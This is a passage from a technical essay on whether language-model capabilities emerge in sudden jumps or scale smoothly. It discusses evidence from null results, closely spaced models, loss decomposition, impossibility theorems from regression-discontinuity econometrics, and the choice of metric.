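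The meaning of a successful test depends on how researchers chose the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a margin for back pain of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, the point at which patients say they feel slightly better. If a test excludes a difference that large, patients would not notice the benefit. Other researchers set the margin at the effect that an earlier study had a 33 percent chance of detecting. *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which reports an attempt to replicate an electrical brain stimulation experiment, explains that excluding such an effect makes the original evidence unconvincing but does not show that there is no effect.

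Bayes factors can also support a null hypothesis. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. The ratios in the first table are Bayes factors for a test that reports only "jump" or "no jump". Using the measured excess of 7.5 points gives more detail, but requires specifying the size of the jump being compared with no excess. If the errors follow a bell curve, the result favours no excess over a 30-point jump by about 8,000 to 1, is neutral between no excess and a 15-point jump, and favours a 10-point jump over no excess by 2.7 to 1, even though the measured excess was not statistically significant.

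Severity and Bayes factors can therefore give different impressions of the same data. The claim that the excess is at most 15 points passes with a severity of 0.93, although the Bayes factor between 0 and 15 points is neutral. This is because severity depends on the higher scores that a 15-point jump would usually have produced, while the Bayes factor depends only on the observed score, which lies halfway between the two predictions. On either measure, "no jump was found" means little unless the size of the jump is specified.

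### The case for smoothness, and when null results add up

The best argument for the smooth view starts from the regularity of the scaling laws and does not rely on any single null result. Someone who finds that regularity persuasive might reasonably start out 80 percent confident that capability scales smoothly, instead of 50 percent. One null result from a test with 50 percent power would then raise their confidence to 88 percent.

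Smooth loss curves are decent evidence against a general jump in capability and weak evidence about any particular task. If many abilities jumped at the same model size, the overall loss would probably show it, but a jump in one narrow ability could go unnoticed in the average. Mayo and Spanos would also object to relying on prior beliefs, because they judge a claim by how well researchers have tested it, not by how probable it seems.

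A defender of smooth scaling doesn't need one decisive experiment, because weak evidence accumulates. When null results are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Ten null results at 20 percent power raise belief in smoothness from 50 to 85 percent, and twenty raise it to 97 percent.

But the same product must include the positive results. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, in heart attack patients. Only five found a significant effect, yet the pooled data showed a 22 percent reduction in deaths. Suppose each trial had 20 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. The 19 null results together favour "no effect" by 26 to 1, while the five positive ones favour an effect by 1,024 to 1. Combined, they favour an effect by about 39 to 1. On the same assumptions, one sound detection of a jump would cancel about eight null results.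 Wei's kink in the loss on phonetic transliteration might be such a detection, but he judged it by eye, and nobody knows that method's false-alarm rate.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests don't share a flaw that could hide a jump from all of them. Researchers could rescore the GPT-3 models' answers with ten different metrics and get ten null results, but none would show what happens in the wide gap in size between the two largest models. Tests that share the same questions or method of analysis have similar problems.

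Even a modest chance that the tests share a flaw limits how much evidence repeated tests can provide. Each test in the table has 50 percent power. The last column allows for a one-in-five chance that all the tests share a flaw. With that flaw, each test would indicate a jump only 5 percent of the time, whether or not there is one.

| Null results | Belief in smooth if the tests are independent | Belief in smooth with a one-in-five chance of a shared flaw |
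|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 62% |
| 5 | 96% | 81% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 83% |

Because the tests may have the flaw, no number of null results can raise confidence that capability scales smoothly above 83.3 percent. An eleventh test of the same kind would add almost nothing. A null result from a test that certainly lacks the flaw, also with 50 percent power, would raise the figure to 90 percent.

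## Where can a real jump hide?

Repeated failures to find a jump are weaker evidence when the studies share a flaw, and published scaling studies share several. They compare models of widely separated sizes, use tests with few questions, or average over questions that call for different skills. Each practice can hide a jump but can also make a gradual rise look sudden, so correcting it may help either side of the debate.

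### Between the tested sizes

The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues queried, with 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, are nearly five doublings apart in size. Suppose a model family scores 20 percent at 6.7 billion parameters and 80 percent at 175 billion. The score might climb by about 13 points with each doubling, or it might stay at 20 percent up to 60 billion parameters and reach 80 percent by 70 billion. If a jump means a rise of at least 30 points within one doubling, only the second curve contains one. Both curves fit both measurements, so we can't determine which is correct under any metric without testing a model between those two sizes.

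Testing only a few large models can hide a jump, because a line drawn between two distant points turns the jump into a slope. Schaeffer and colleagues list the same sparse sampling among the reasons why smooth improvement can look sudden.

A wide gap between tested model sizes is less of a problem where the score barely changes across it. If scores never fall as models grow, a gap over which the score rises by 5 points can't contain a 30-point jump.

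With four more GPT-3 models, at about 13, 27, 54 and 107 billion parameters, each model above 6.7 billion would be at most twice the size of the one before, but training them would be expensive. Close spacing is cheaper with small models. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models of seven sizes, from 0.036 to 2.45 billion parameters, each 1.6 to 3 times as large as the one before. Their largest model is about a seventieth the size of the largest GPT-3 model.

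Another remedy is to pool models from many developers. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) does this with 56 language models. Pooling fills many gaps, but models that are neighbours in scale may also differ in training data and design, so scale may not be the cause of an abrupt difference between them.

### Scores too low to register

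A model with a true success rate of 3 percent would miss every question on a 100-question test about one time in twenty, so a zero on the plot is compatible with any true rate up to about 3 percent. With 1,000 questions, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent.

A difference of three percentage points in test scores can conceal a large jump in the underlying skill. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, errors are independent, and per-token accuracy jumps from 10 to 40 percent between two model sizes. Exact-match accuracy then rises from 0.001 percent to about 1 percent. On a test of 100 questions, the better model still has more than a one-in-three chance of scoring zero, so the 30-point jump in per-token accuracy could easily not appear in the scores.

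A test with too few questions can also produce a false jump. If a model's true success rates at five successive sizes are 0.1, 0.4, 1.6, 6.4 and 25.6 percent, the rate quadruples at each step. A 100-question test would typically give scores of about 0, 0, 2, 6 and 26, which look like no ability followed by a sudden rise.

Hu and colleagues increased the resolution without writing more questions. Their method, PassUntil, makes a model answer the same question until it has succeeded a fixed number of times, r. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stopped after a maximum number of attempts, usually 100,000.

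These estimates are too high on average when r is 1. If the true success rate is one in 1,000, the average estimate is about seven in 1,000, because a lucky success on an early attempt produces a very large estimate. Requiring two successes lowers the average to about two in 1,000. With r = 1, the overestimate is proportionally larger for weaker models, so growth from a very low success rate looks slower than it is.

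Hu and colleagues derived the same kind of law as Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the loss summed over the whole answer (−ln of the success rate) falls by the same proportion each time the model doubles in size. They fitted this law to the six smaller models and forecast the score of the largest. For one forecast, they used the average score on each task. For the other, they fitted each question separately and also used the loss on the correct answer where small models almost never succeeded. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and Emoji Movie asks for the title of a film described in emojis.

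| Task (training data) | Actual score | Forecast from averages | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (code and text) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (code and text) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The 0.05 percent deviation reported in the paper's abstract is from the first row. On Emoji Movie, the question-by-question forecast was off by 19 percent. These are still good forecasts for scores that an ordinary test would barely detect. Emoji Movie is a standard example of an emergent ability, and with one attempt at each of the 41 questions used, even the largest model would usually have scored zero. But the forecasts extend only from 1.5 to 2.45 billion parameters, and all the scores are low, so they don't show whether the same curve continues where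 scores rise steeply.

The law failed on another group of tasks, in which a model must infer an unusual pattern from four examples, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five of the eight tasks, the summed loss fell by a growing proportion as models got larger, so performance rose faster than the fitted law predicted. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so even this method could not measure their success rates. Each task had only 20 questions. The curves were smooth, so they are evidence of a rise that the standard law would underpredict, but not of a jump.

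Hu and colleagues prove that a need for several reasoning steps can't explain the acceleration. If each step follows the law, the whole answer improves no faster than the law predicts as models grow, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that a model has more than one internal mechanism for a task and succeeds if any of them does. The invented figures below show how this could produce a jump. The old mechanism's loss falls by 5 percent with each doubling, the new one's halves, and the model's score depends on whichever loss is lower.

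| Relative size | Loss, old mechanism | Loss, new mechanism | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | 1.8% |
| 2 | 3.8 | 8 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 | 2.7% |
| 8 | 3.4 | 2 | 14% |
| 16 | 3.3 | 1 | 37% |

A forecaster using the scores of the three smallest models would predict about 4 percent for the largest. The new mechanism improves steadily, but the scores don't reflect this until it overtakes the old one. More attempts per question would not improve the forecast, since the small models' scores are already accurate. Hu and colleagues found that a two-mechanism curve fits their data better than the law does, but the curve has four adjustable numbers and the law has two. They call their check of the hypothesis superficial.

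PassUntil is not designed for multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds too often. On 100 questions with four options, a model that guesses will score 25 on average, typically varying by about 4 points. Early progress from 25 to 28 percent would be indistinguishable from chance.

### Inside an average

Small abrupt steps can add up to a smooth scaling law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that models learn in indivisible pieces, or quanta, such as a fact or a procedure for continuing a numbered list. A model either has a piece or lacks it. Larger models have more of them, and they acquire the most frequently useful pieces first. Suppose the k-th most useful piece comes up with frequency

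p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

A model that has learned the first n pieces still loses out whenever text calls for piece n+1 or any later one. Adding up those frequencies gives

loss − floor ∝ n^−α

If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size and the loss follows a power law.

In the toy case below, α is 1, each piece takes up a million parameters, and the loss on a question is 1 if the model lacks the piece required to answer it and 0 otherwise.

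| Parameters (millions) | Average loss | Loss on questions needing piece 5 | Loss on questions needing piece 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The average roughly halves with each doubling, even though no individual skill improves gradually. Learning piece 20 lowers the average by about 5 percent. With the α of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues measured for real language models, it would lower the average (above the floor) by only 0.4 percent. So if the jumps come at scattered sizes, a smooth average is about as likely when every skill jumps as when none does.

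Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to fit the theory. In each of its 500 subtasks, a network must determine whether a particular set of three bits in a string of ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks follow a power law, so some come up far more often than others. They trained small networks of different widths and found that the average loss fell along a power law, while each subtask had its own rough network size below which networks failed and above which they succeeded.

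*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured how much averaging smooths out jumps during a single training run on 64 tasks of the same type. The loss on each task collapsed at its own time, but the fall in the weighted average was 22.6 times as wide as the fall on the median task. In a variant where every task needed one skill of its own and one shared with other tasks, the paper highlights a task whose loss fell in two separate steps. A task that draws on many skills could have so many steps that even its own loss curve looks smooth.

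The evidence from real text is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one size, but for most it improved gradually over several. They interpret the gradual cases as tokens that depend on many pieces at once. This makes the theory hard to refute, since it can explain either kind of curve by assuming that a token depends on one piece or many. They concede that smooth underlying learning might be a simpler explanation, and that the sharp drops might be noise, since they had only one run at each size.

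The theory's other predictions have had mixed success. Given how the Pythia models scale, it predicts that the frequencies of the pieces should fall with rank along a power law with exponent −1.08. Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens that seemed to use the same parts of a model and got −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The same method gave about −1.1 on the artificial dataset, where the true exponent was −1.4. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory can accurately predict how quickly loss falls with parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps.

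If the theory is right, comparing models that differ only in size could also fail to reveal jumps that depend on data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory to training with a limited supply of text, and points out that repeated passes over the same text do not add new rare skills. A larger model trained on that text might never learn a skill that it would have learned from twice as much text.

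### Splitting the loss apart

The simplest way to look for jumps hidden by an average loss is to examine the loss on each example separately. But one example may depend on several skills, so *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) also divides the loss on each example into parts.

Training moves a model's parameters through a space with one dimension per parameter. A method called POLCA breaks each movement into components along a set of chosen directions. These were the directions in which the loss surface curved most sharply, and new ones were added as training went on. POLCA estimates how much each component changed the loss on each example by multiplying the slope of the loss in that direction by the distance moved, then adding a correction for curvature. Summing these estimates over training gives each example one curve per direction.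 An algorithm then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The researchers first trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups corresponded to digit positions (hundreds, tens and so on). No group isolated carrying, since at most 51 percent of the digits in any group involved a carry. When they used POLCA instead, that figure rose to 97 percent in the best group, and the curves for some groups changed sharply while the ordinary loss on the same digits was much smoother.

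A model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, gave similar results. For 22 of the 26 directions the researchers examined, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group consisted mostly of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Grouping by ordinary loss revealed no breakthroughs except very early in training.

Whether these count as jumps in capability is debatable. The sharp change is in one component of the loss, and the other components smooth it out. Someone who tested the arithmetic model throughout training would have seen its carrying improve fairly gradually. POLCA is therefore evidence that learning has abrupt parts, which matters if the same mechanism operates throughout, but it is weaker evidence that performance rises steeply.

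Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a jump that was visible in the average loss. They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with three seeds. In every run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. At the start of the drop, attention in parts of the model began to focus on grammatically related words. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. These changes were abrupt on continuous metrics too.

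Chen and colleagues penalised the attention pattern during training to test whether it was responsible. With the penalty, neither change appeared clearly, and accuracy on the grammar test after 100,000 steps was 67 percent instead of 74. Learning syntax probably had a visible effect on the overall loss because syntax helps to predict so many words. But the loss curve showed only one steep fall, while the more specific measurements showed two events.

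Chen and colleagues, like Kangaslahti and colleagues, studied changes during training, which need not produce a jump between finished models of different sizes.

### Opposite trends that cancel

An average can also stay flat because its parts move in opposite directions. If a model family's score on easy questions falls from 70 to 55 while its score on an equal number of hard questions rises from 10 to 25, the overall score stays at 40.

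Wu and Lo report this pattern on six multiple-choice tasks. The largest was MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions on academic and general knowledge, which they divided into ten groups by difficulty. They used a graded score based on the probability a model gave to the right option. As scale increased, performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while performance on hard questions fell before it rose. These trends roughly cancelled out until a threshold, after which performance improved on both easy and hard questions and the overall score climbed sharply.

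They suggest that performance on hard questions declines because growing models first learn an easier task that leads them to wrong answers. One question was where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29 percent to the option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18 percent to the correct one.

A flat score is therefore poor evidence that nothing is changing. In principle, a large jump on some questions could cancel out an equally large fall on others. The trends Wu and Lo found were more gradual. They help explain why the later rise looked so sudden, since the small models' outputs had been changing all along.

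### When the split creates the jump

Dividing the data can also produce apparent jumps where the underlying change was gradual. If the data is divided into single questions and each answer is scored as right or wrong, any lasting improvement on a question appears as a step from 0 to 1. To find out whether a change was really abrupt, researchers need to give partial credit when scoring each part.

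Even with graded credit, the way examples are selected can create a false jump. Suppose the loss on thousands of examples falls slowly, with independent random noise in every measurement of the change. If a researcher picks one short stretch of training and groups the tenth of examples whose loss fell most during it, their average fall will exceed the general trend by about 1.75 standard deviations of the noise. The group's curve will show a sudden drop in that stretch, but the drop would disappear if the same examples were measured again with fresh noise. The most abrupt curves among 10 million tokens could be a result of the same effect.

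POLCA groups examples by the shape of their curves, so the risk applies to it as well. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve bends most sharply, with no minimum size, so even a nearly straight curve has one. They call a breakthrough hidden if it comes, on average for the group, after the overall loss has flattened. In the arithmetic experiment, 35.5 percent of the groups had a hidden breakthrough.

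Replacing the directions with random ones lowered the figure to 3.1 percent, so whether grouping produces late breakthroughs depends on the directions. But this check does not show how large the breakthroughs were, or whether choosing directions for sharp curvature favours sharp bends. The evidence that the groups are meaningful is stronger, because whether a digit involves a carry is determined by the sum, independently of the loss curve. Even random directions produced a group in which 90 percent of digits involved a carry.

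Wu and Lo ranked questions by the average score of the models below the threshold, then plotted the trends of those same models. Their forecasting method fits separate curves to easy and hard questions below the threshold and extends them. It predicted the later rise better than a standard S-shaped curve, but they had picked the threshold by eye and chosen the types of curve after seeing the pattern in both cases.

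Ranking questions this way could create opposite trends among models that have learned nothing about the subject. For example, the smallest models might give each of four options a probability of 25 percent, while somewhat larger ones give the first option 50 percent whatever the question. Questions whose first option is correct would then rank as easy and the rest as hard. As this bias develops, scores would rise on the easy group and fall on the hard one. If still larger models lost the bias, both groups would return to their starting scores, and the plot would show a hump and a dip although no model had learned anything. The bias can't explain why both groups improve beyond the threshold, so that improvement is better evidence of learning.

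The safest remedy is to define the groups before looking at the curves. Michaud and colleagues could do this because they built the subtasks themselves, and Chen and colleagues used an existing grammar test. When researchers must discover the groups, they can use half of the examples to find them, write down a rule such as "digits that involve a carry", and apply it to the other half. Ranking questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would also remove the effects of luck, but not the effects of biases that both sets share. Presenting the options in several orders would expose a bias toward the first one. A tendency to overlook negations would be harder to detect. Researchers would have to write pairs of questions that differ only in the word "not".

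## What can no amount of data show without further assumptions?

With closer model sizes, more questions and finer groups, researchers are less likely to miss a jump. But no amount of data can show whether a curve has a true break (a discontinuity), because a steep enough slope would fit the data just as well. Researchers can learn about breaks from data only if they first assume something about the curve.

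### Why a break looks like a steep slope

Suppose a model family's expected score, meaning its average over all seeds and all questions of the same kind, is 20 percent below 10 billion parameters and 80 percent at or above that size. Researchers test models with 8 and 16 billion parameters and get scores of 20 and 80 percent. A continuous curve that stays at 20 percent up to 9 billion parameters, climbs to 80 percent by 10 billion and stays there passes through the same two points.

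The researchers could train another model, with 9.9 billion parameters. If it scores 20, that curve is wrong, but one that climbs between 9.9 and 10 billion still fits. Each new model rules out some slopes and leaves steeper ones. If we treat size as continuous, any finite list of sizes has gaps, so some continuous curve always fits.

More test questions and more seeds don't help either. A curve with a break and a continuous curve that matches it at every tested size predict the same expected scores, and the scores can vary around those expectations in the same way. If they do, a test that reports a break 80 percent of the time when the true curve has one will also report a break 80 percent of the time when the true curve is the continuous one.

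However many sizes we test, we can draw a continuous curve through the results, and we can also draw one that fits them equally well but has a break between two tested sizes. Without further assumptions, we therefore can't tell from the data whether there is a break.

### The impossibility theorems

Economists have the same problem with regression discontinuity designs, which estimate the effect of a rule by comparing cases just above and just below its cutoff. For example, Chicago schools used a reading score to decide which students were eligible for a summer programme. Students on either side of the cutoff should be very similar if their scores were close to it, so a jump in later test scores at the cutoff measures the programme's effect.

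Kamat (2018), in *On Nonparametric Inference in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, proved that under the usual assumptions no test for such a jump can be both reliable and useful. A test's size is its highest false-alarm rate over all the situations without a jump. The theorem is

power ≤ size

for every test, every number of observations and every jump. A test that never exceeds 5 percent false alarms will therefore detect a jump at most 5 percent of the time, however large the jump is. A researcher could do as well by ignoring the data and announcing a jump at random one time in twenty.

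The usual assumptions do require the curve to be smooth on each side of the cutoff. But they set no common limit on how steep it can be, or on how far from the cutoff the smoothness has to extend. The proof exploits this freedom:

1. Take any situation with a jump at the cutoff, say of 30 points.
2. Draw a window around the cutoff so narrow that only one student in a million falls inside it. Within the window, replace the students' results with results from a situation that has no jump. The altered curve has no jump at the cutoff. (It may have breaks at the edges of the window, which the assumptions allow.)
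3. A sample of 1,000 students will miss the window at least 99.9 percent of the time, and then the two situations produce the same data. The probability that the test reports a jump can therefore differ between them by at most 0.1 percentage points.
4. Make the window narrower, and this difference shrinks towards zero. The test's false-alarm rate can thus come as close as we like to its power, so its size cannot be smaller than its power.

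Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, reach a similar result using continuous curves that climb ever more steeply through the cutoff as the situations without a jump. They also show more generally that if situations without an effect can come arbitrarily close to every situation with one, no test can have more power than size, provided its verdict does not depend on the data taking certain exact values. Standard tests meet this condition. The result also covers kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. The kink that Wei saw in the loss on phonetic transliteration might therefore be a very tight bend, and no amount of extra data would settle which it is.

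Estimating the size of the break is no easier. Bertanha and Moreira show that if a method always gives confidence intervals of finite average length, its guaranteed coverage is zero, meaning that for some curves the intervals will almost always miss the break's true size.

Their simulations show that the problem can matter with realistic slopes. They generated samples of 500 observations modelled on elections to the US House of Representatives, where the outcome jumps by 0.04 as a party's margin of victory passes zero. They calibrated a standard test to give false alarms 5 percent of the time on a smooth curve. The test gave false alarms up to 13 percent of the time on continuous curves about as steep as the election data. When they recalibrated it to allow for a slope that steep, it detected a real jump of 0.04 only 6.5 percent of the time.

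These designs have a large advantage over studies of language models because researchers know from the rule where the break would be and can collect as many observations as possible around that point. Someone studying model scaling has perhaps five model sizes and doesn't know which gap between them to search.

### If larger models never do worse

We can limit the size of an unobserved jump by assuming that expected performance never falls with scale. Expected scores between two tested scales then lie between the expected scores at those scales, so any jump in that range can be no larger than the difference between those two scores.

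Suppose five models, each twice the size of the one before, score 10, 14, 19, 23 and 28. If scores never fall as size increases, and we ignore sampling error, no jump between neighbouring sizes can exceed 5 points. A doubling that starts between two tested sizes covers parts of two gaps, so the score could rise by up to 9 points within it. Under this assumption, five scores are enough to rule out a 30-point jump anywhere in the tested range.

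Sampling error loosens the limit. If each model answered 1,000 questions, the standard error of the rise from 23 to 28 is

√(0.23 × 0.77 / 1000 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 1000) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the observed rise gives a 95 percent upper limit of roughly 8 points for a jump in that gap. A limit that holds for all four gaps at once is slightly higher, about 9. With only 100 questions per model, the limit for the last gap alone would be 15.

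This calculation covers the choice of questions but not the choice of seed. If scores typically varied by 3 points between seeds and the researchers trained one model at each size, the limit on a jump in the last gap would be about 13 points. More questions and more seeds would bring it down towards 5. To get below 5, they would have to train a model of a size in between. If its expected score were 25 or 26, no jump on either side of it could exceed 3 points.

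Kwon and Kwon (2020), in *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs under Monotonicity*, use the same assumption to build a confidence interval that is valid for every monotone curve (here, one that never falls), however steep. The interval limits the size of the jump only from above. Apart from sampling error, observations to the right of the cutoff can only overstate the curve's height just after it, and those to the left can only understate the height just before it, so comparing them can exaggerate the jump but cannot understate it.

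The same is true of model scores. The assumption can rule out jumps, but it can never show that one occurred. If three models score 10, 12 and 70, it allows either a 58-point jump between the last two or a steady climb.

The assumption also has to hold for whatever the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Suppose the overall score rises by 5 points, and a tenth of the questions involve carrying. If no group of questions gets worse, the score on the carrying questions could have jumped by as much as 50 points while the rest stayed the same. If other groups can get worse, as Wu and Lo's opposite trends suggest, the jump could be even larger.

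### When larger models do worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger language models perform worse. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran its eleven winning tasks on PaLM models of four sizes. As size increased, performance got worse on four tasks, improved on one, and fell and then rose on six. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of those six. Hindsight Neglect tests judging bets by their expected value, and Modus Tollens tests logical deduction.

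| Task | 1bn | 8bn | 62bn | 540bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Modus Tollens | 100 | 0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |

On Hindsight Neglect, the score rises by nearly 25 points within the range between the 1-billion and 62-billion models. Someone who tested only those two models would see a drop of about 2 points. If they attributed the drop to sampling error and assumed that scores never fall, they would wrongly conclude that no sizable jump could have occurred between the two sizes. On Modus Tollens, they would see a fall of 42 points between the same two models and miss a rise of nearly 58 points within that range.

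Like Wu and Lo, the researchers suggest that as models grow, they first learn an easier task that leads them to the wrong answer. In Hindsight Neglect, that task would be judging a bet by how it turned out. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The examples are also extreme, since the contest selected for tasks on which larger models do worse. The smallest PaLM model had trained on about a twentieth as much text as the others, so the first fall in scores may not be due to parameter count alone. The prompt also affects the scores. Models of every size scored almost 100 percent on Modus Tollens when the prompt included a worked example with written reasoning.

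Performance can also improve and then decline as models get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) found this in *Inverse Scaling* on a task that tests whether models resist instructions planted in their input. Steady improvement therefore doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue at larger sizes.

Scores also fall with scale on some ordinary benchmarks. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested 19 vision-language models from four families on questions about images, comparing larger and smaller models within each family on each category of question. In 375 of 10,434 comparisons, the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. Most of these cases are weak evidence, since only 133 would be statistically significant even without correcting for the number of comparisons. But some gaps are large. On 150 jigsaw questions, a model with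 4 billion parameters beat one with 32 billion by 22 points.

Whole-benchmark scores mostly rose with size in this study, so the assumption is safer for a broad average than for a narrow category of questions. But a jump is also harder to see in a broad average. Models in the same family can also differ in training data and design, so some of the falls in score may be unrelated to scale.

Researchers also cannot safely borrow the assumption from another study of the same benchmark. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared two sets of models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Performance followed a clean trend in one set but rose and fell in the other, where the test offered fewer answer choices. The two sets also differed in other ways, so the number of choices may not be the reason.

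A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. If the expected score can fall by no more than 10 points in total within a gap, the largest possible jump there is the observed rise plus 10. An observed rise of 5 points would then rule out jumps of more than 15. For the gap on Hindsight Neglect, the assumption would have to allow a fall of at least 27 points, which is too large to rule out much.

### A limit on steepness

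The other option is to limit how steep a smooth curve can be. Kamat shows that the proof of the impossibility theorem fails if all the curves under consideration obey the same limits on slope and curvature within a fixed distance of the cutoff. An existing test then has the correct false-alarm rate in very large samples.

If a smooth curve can rise by at most C points per doubling of model size, then between two sizes it can rise by at most C times the number of doublings. A larger rise shows that the curve is not smooth in this sense. The table uses a limit of 20 points per doubling and ignores sampling error.

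| Scores | Doublings between sizes | Largest observed rise | Largest rise allowed | Smooth in this sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 19, 23, 28 | 1 | 5 | 20 | not refuted |
| 10, 12, 70 | 2 | 58 | 40 | refuted |
| 10, 12, 70 | 4 | 58 | 80 | not refuted |

A limit on how steeply capability can rise is hard to justify. Kwon and Kwon prefer limits on slope to limits on curvature because people can judge whether a slope is plausible. In elections, a slope of 50 would mean that winning by an extra 0.1 percentage points predicts an extra 5 points in the next election, which is hard to believe. Nobody has comparable experience of how fast a language model's arithmetic can improve, and whether it can improve very fast is the question in dispute. Taking the limit from small models' curves would assume that large models behave the same way.

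A theory can supply the limit instead. Under the formula behind the metric explanation, exact match can rise by at most 47 points over two doublings in model size if each doubling halves the loss. A rise of 58 points would refute that version of the theory, but not one in which the loss falls faster.

Bertanha and Moreira point out that researchers can also avoid the impossibility by testing the null hypothesis that the curve is nowhere steeper than a stated limit, instead of asking whether a steeper stretch is a true break. Defining a jump as a rise of at least a stated size within a stated range has much the same effect. For example, if a jump is a rise of at least 30 points within one doubling of model size, and two models one doubling apart have expected scores of 12 and 70, a jump has occurred regardless of the curve's shape between them. Showing that such a jump occurred requires closely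 spaced models and enough questions and seeds, but no assumption about untested sizes. Ruling one out does require such an assumption, because scores could fall and rise again between the tested sizes.

### What rescaling can remove

A steep rise also depends on the units of the score. Any continuous curve that rises throughout becomes a straight line under some rescaling of its vertical axis. To find the rescaling, look up the size at which the curve reaches each score, and replace the score with that size. Here is an invented family, with size measured in doublings from the smallest model:

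| Parameters | 1bn | 2bn | 4bn | 8bn | 16bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 2 | 3 | 5 | 70 | 95 |
| Rescaled score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

On the new score, the 65-point rise is an ordinary step. The score is continuous, gives graded credit and never reverses the order of two models. But it gives no information about the models beyond their size, because it was built from the table. A researcher who tries many metrics and finds one that gives a smooth curve may have done something similar by accident. The reverse procedure would make a straight line look like a jump, so a definition of "jump" must specify the metric as well as the numbers and the horizontal axis.

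A rescaling is informative when researchers fix it in advance and it could fail to produce a straight line. Suppose another family scores 2, 5, 70, 90 and 95 at the same sizes. With linear interpolation for the missing values, the rescaling gives 0, 2, 3, 3.8 and 4, which is no longer a straight line. The metrics in the 2023 mirage paper, edit distance and the Brier score, are more informative than the invented one because they were not constructed from the models' scores.

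Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, such as exponentiating it. It did so closely on only 18 tasks. On the other 28, performance was noisy, showed no trend, fell, changed direction or improved in a sudden breakthrough. A flexible enough transformation can straighten any continuous curve that rises throughout, so it is informative that a simple one often failed. But many of the 28 failed because performance did not improve steadily, and only the breakthroughs resemble jumps.

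No continuous one-to-one rescaling of the score can remove a true break. If the score jumps from 20 to 60, the rescaling must give those two scores different values, so a gap remains. But the gap can shrink to a hundredth of a point, which no realistic test would detect. Whether there is a break therefore doesn't depend on the choice of units, but data alone cannot confirm one. Data can confirm a steep rise, but only relative to a particular metric.

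Switching from exact match to edit distance is not a one-to-one rescaling, because models with the same score on one metric can differ on the other. Suppose every answer from models below a certain size has one wrong token, while above that size half the answers are perfect and half have two wrong tokens. Exact match jumps from 0 to 50 percent, but the average edit distance stays at 1.

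## Do jumps survive when the metric is continuous?

A jump that persists on a continuous metric cannot be the result of all-or-nothing scoring, so the explanation Schaeffer and colleagues gave for jumps in exact match and multiple choice grade does not apply to it. The jump may still depend on the units of the score (see the previous section). Since 2024, several groups have reported jumps on continuous metrics.

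### A threshold in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against the loss on the training text instead of against model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. On each benchmark, the results for all three sizes fell on roughly the same curve, so a small model trained for a long time scored about as well as a large one trained briefly to the same loss. If this holds generally, it connects jumps within a training run to jumps between models, because more training and more parameters both lower the loss.

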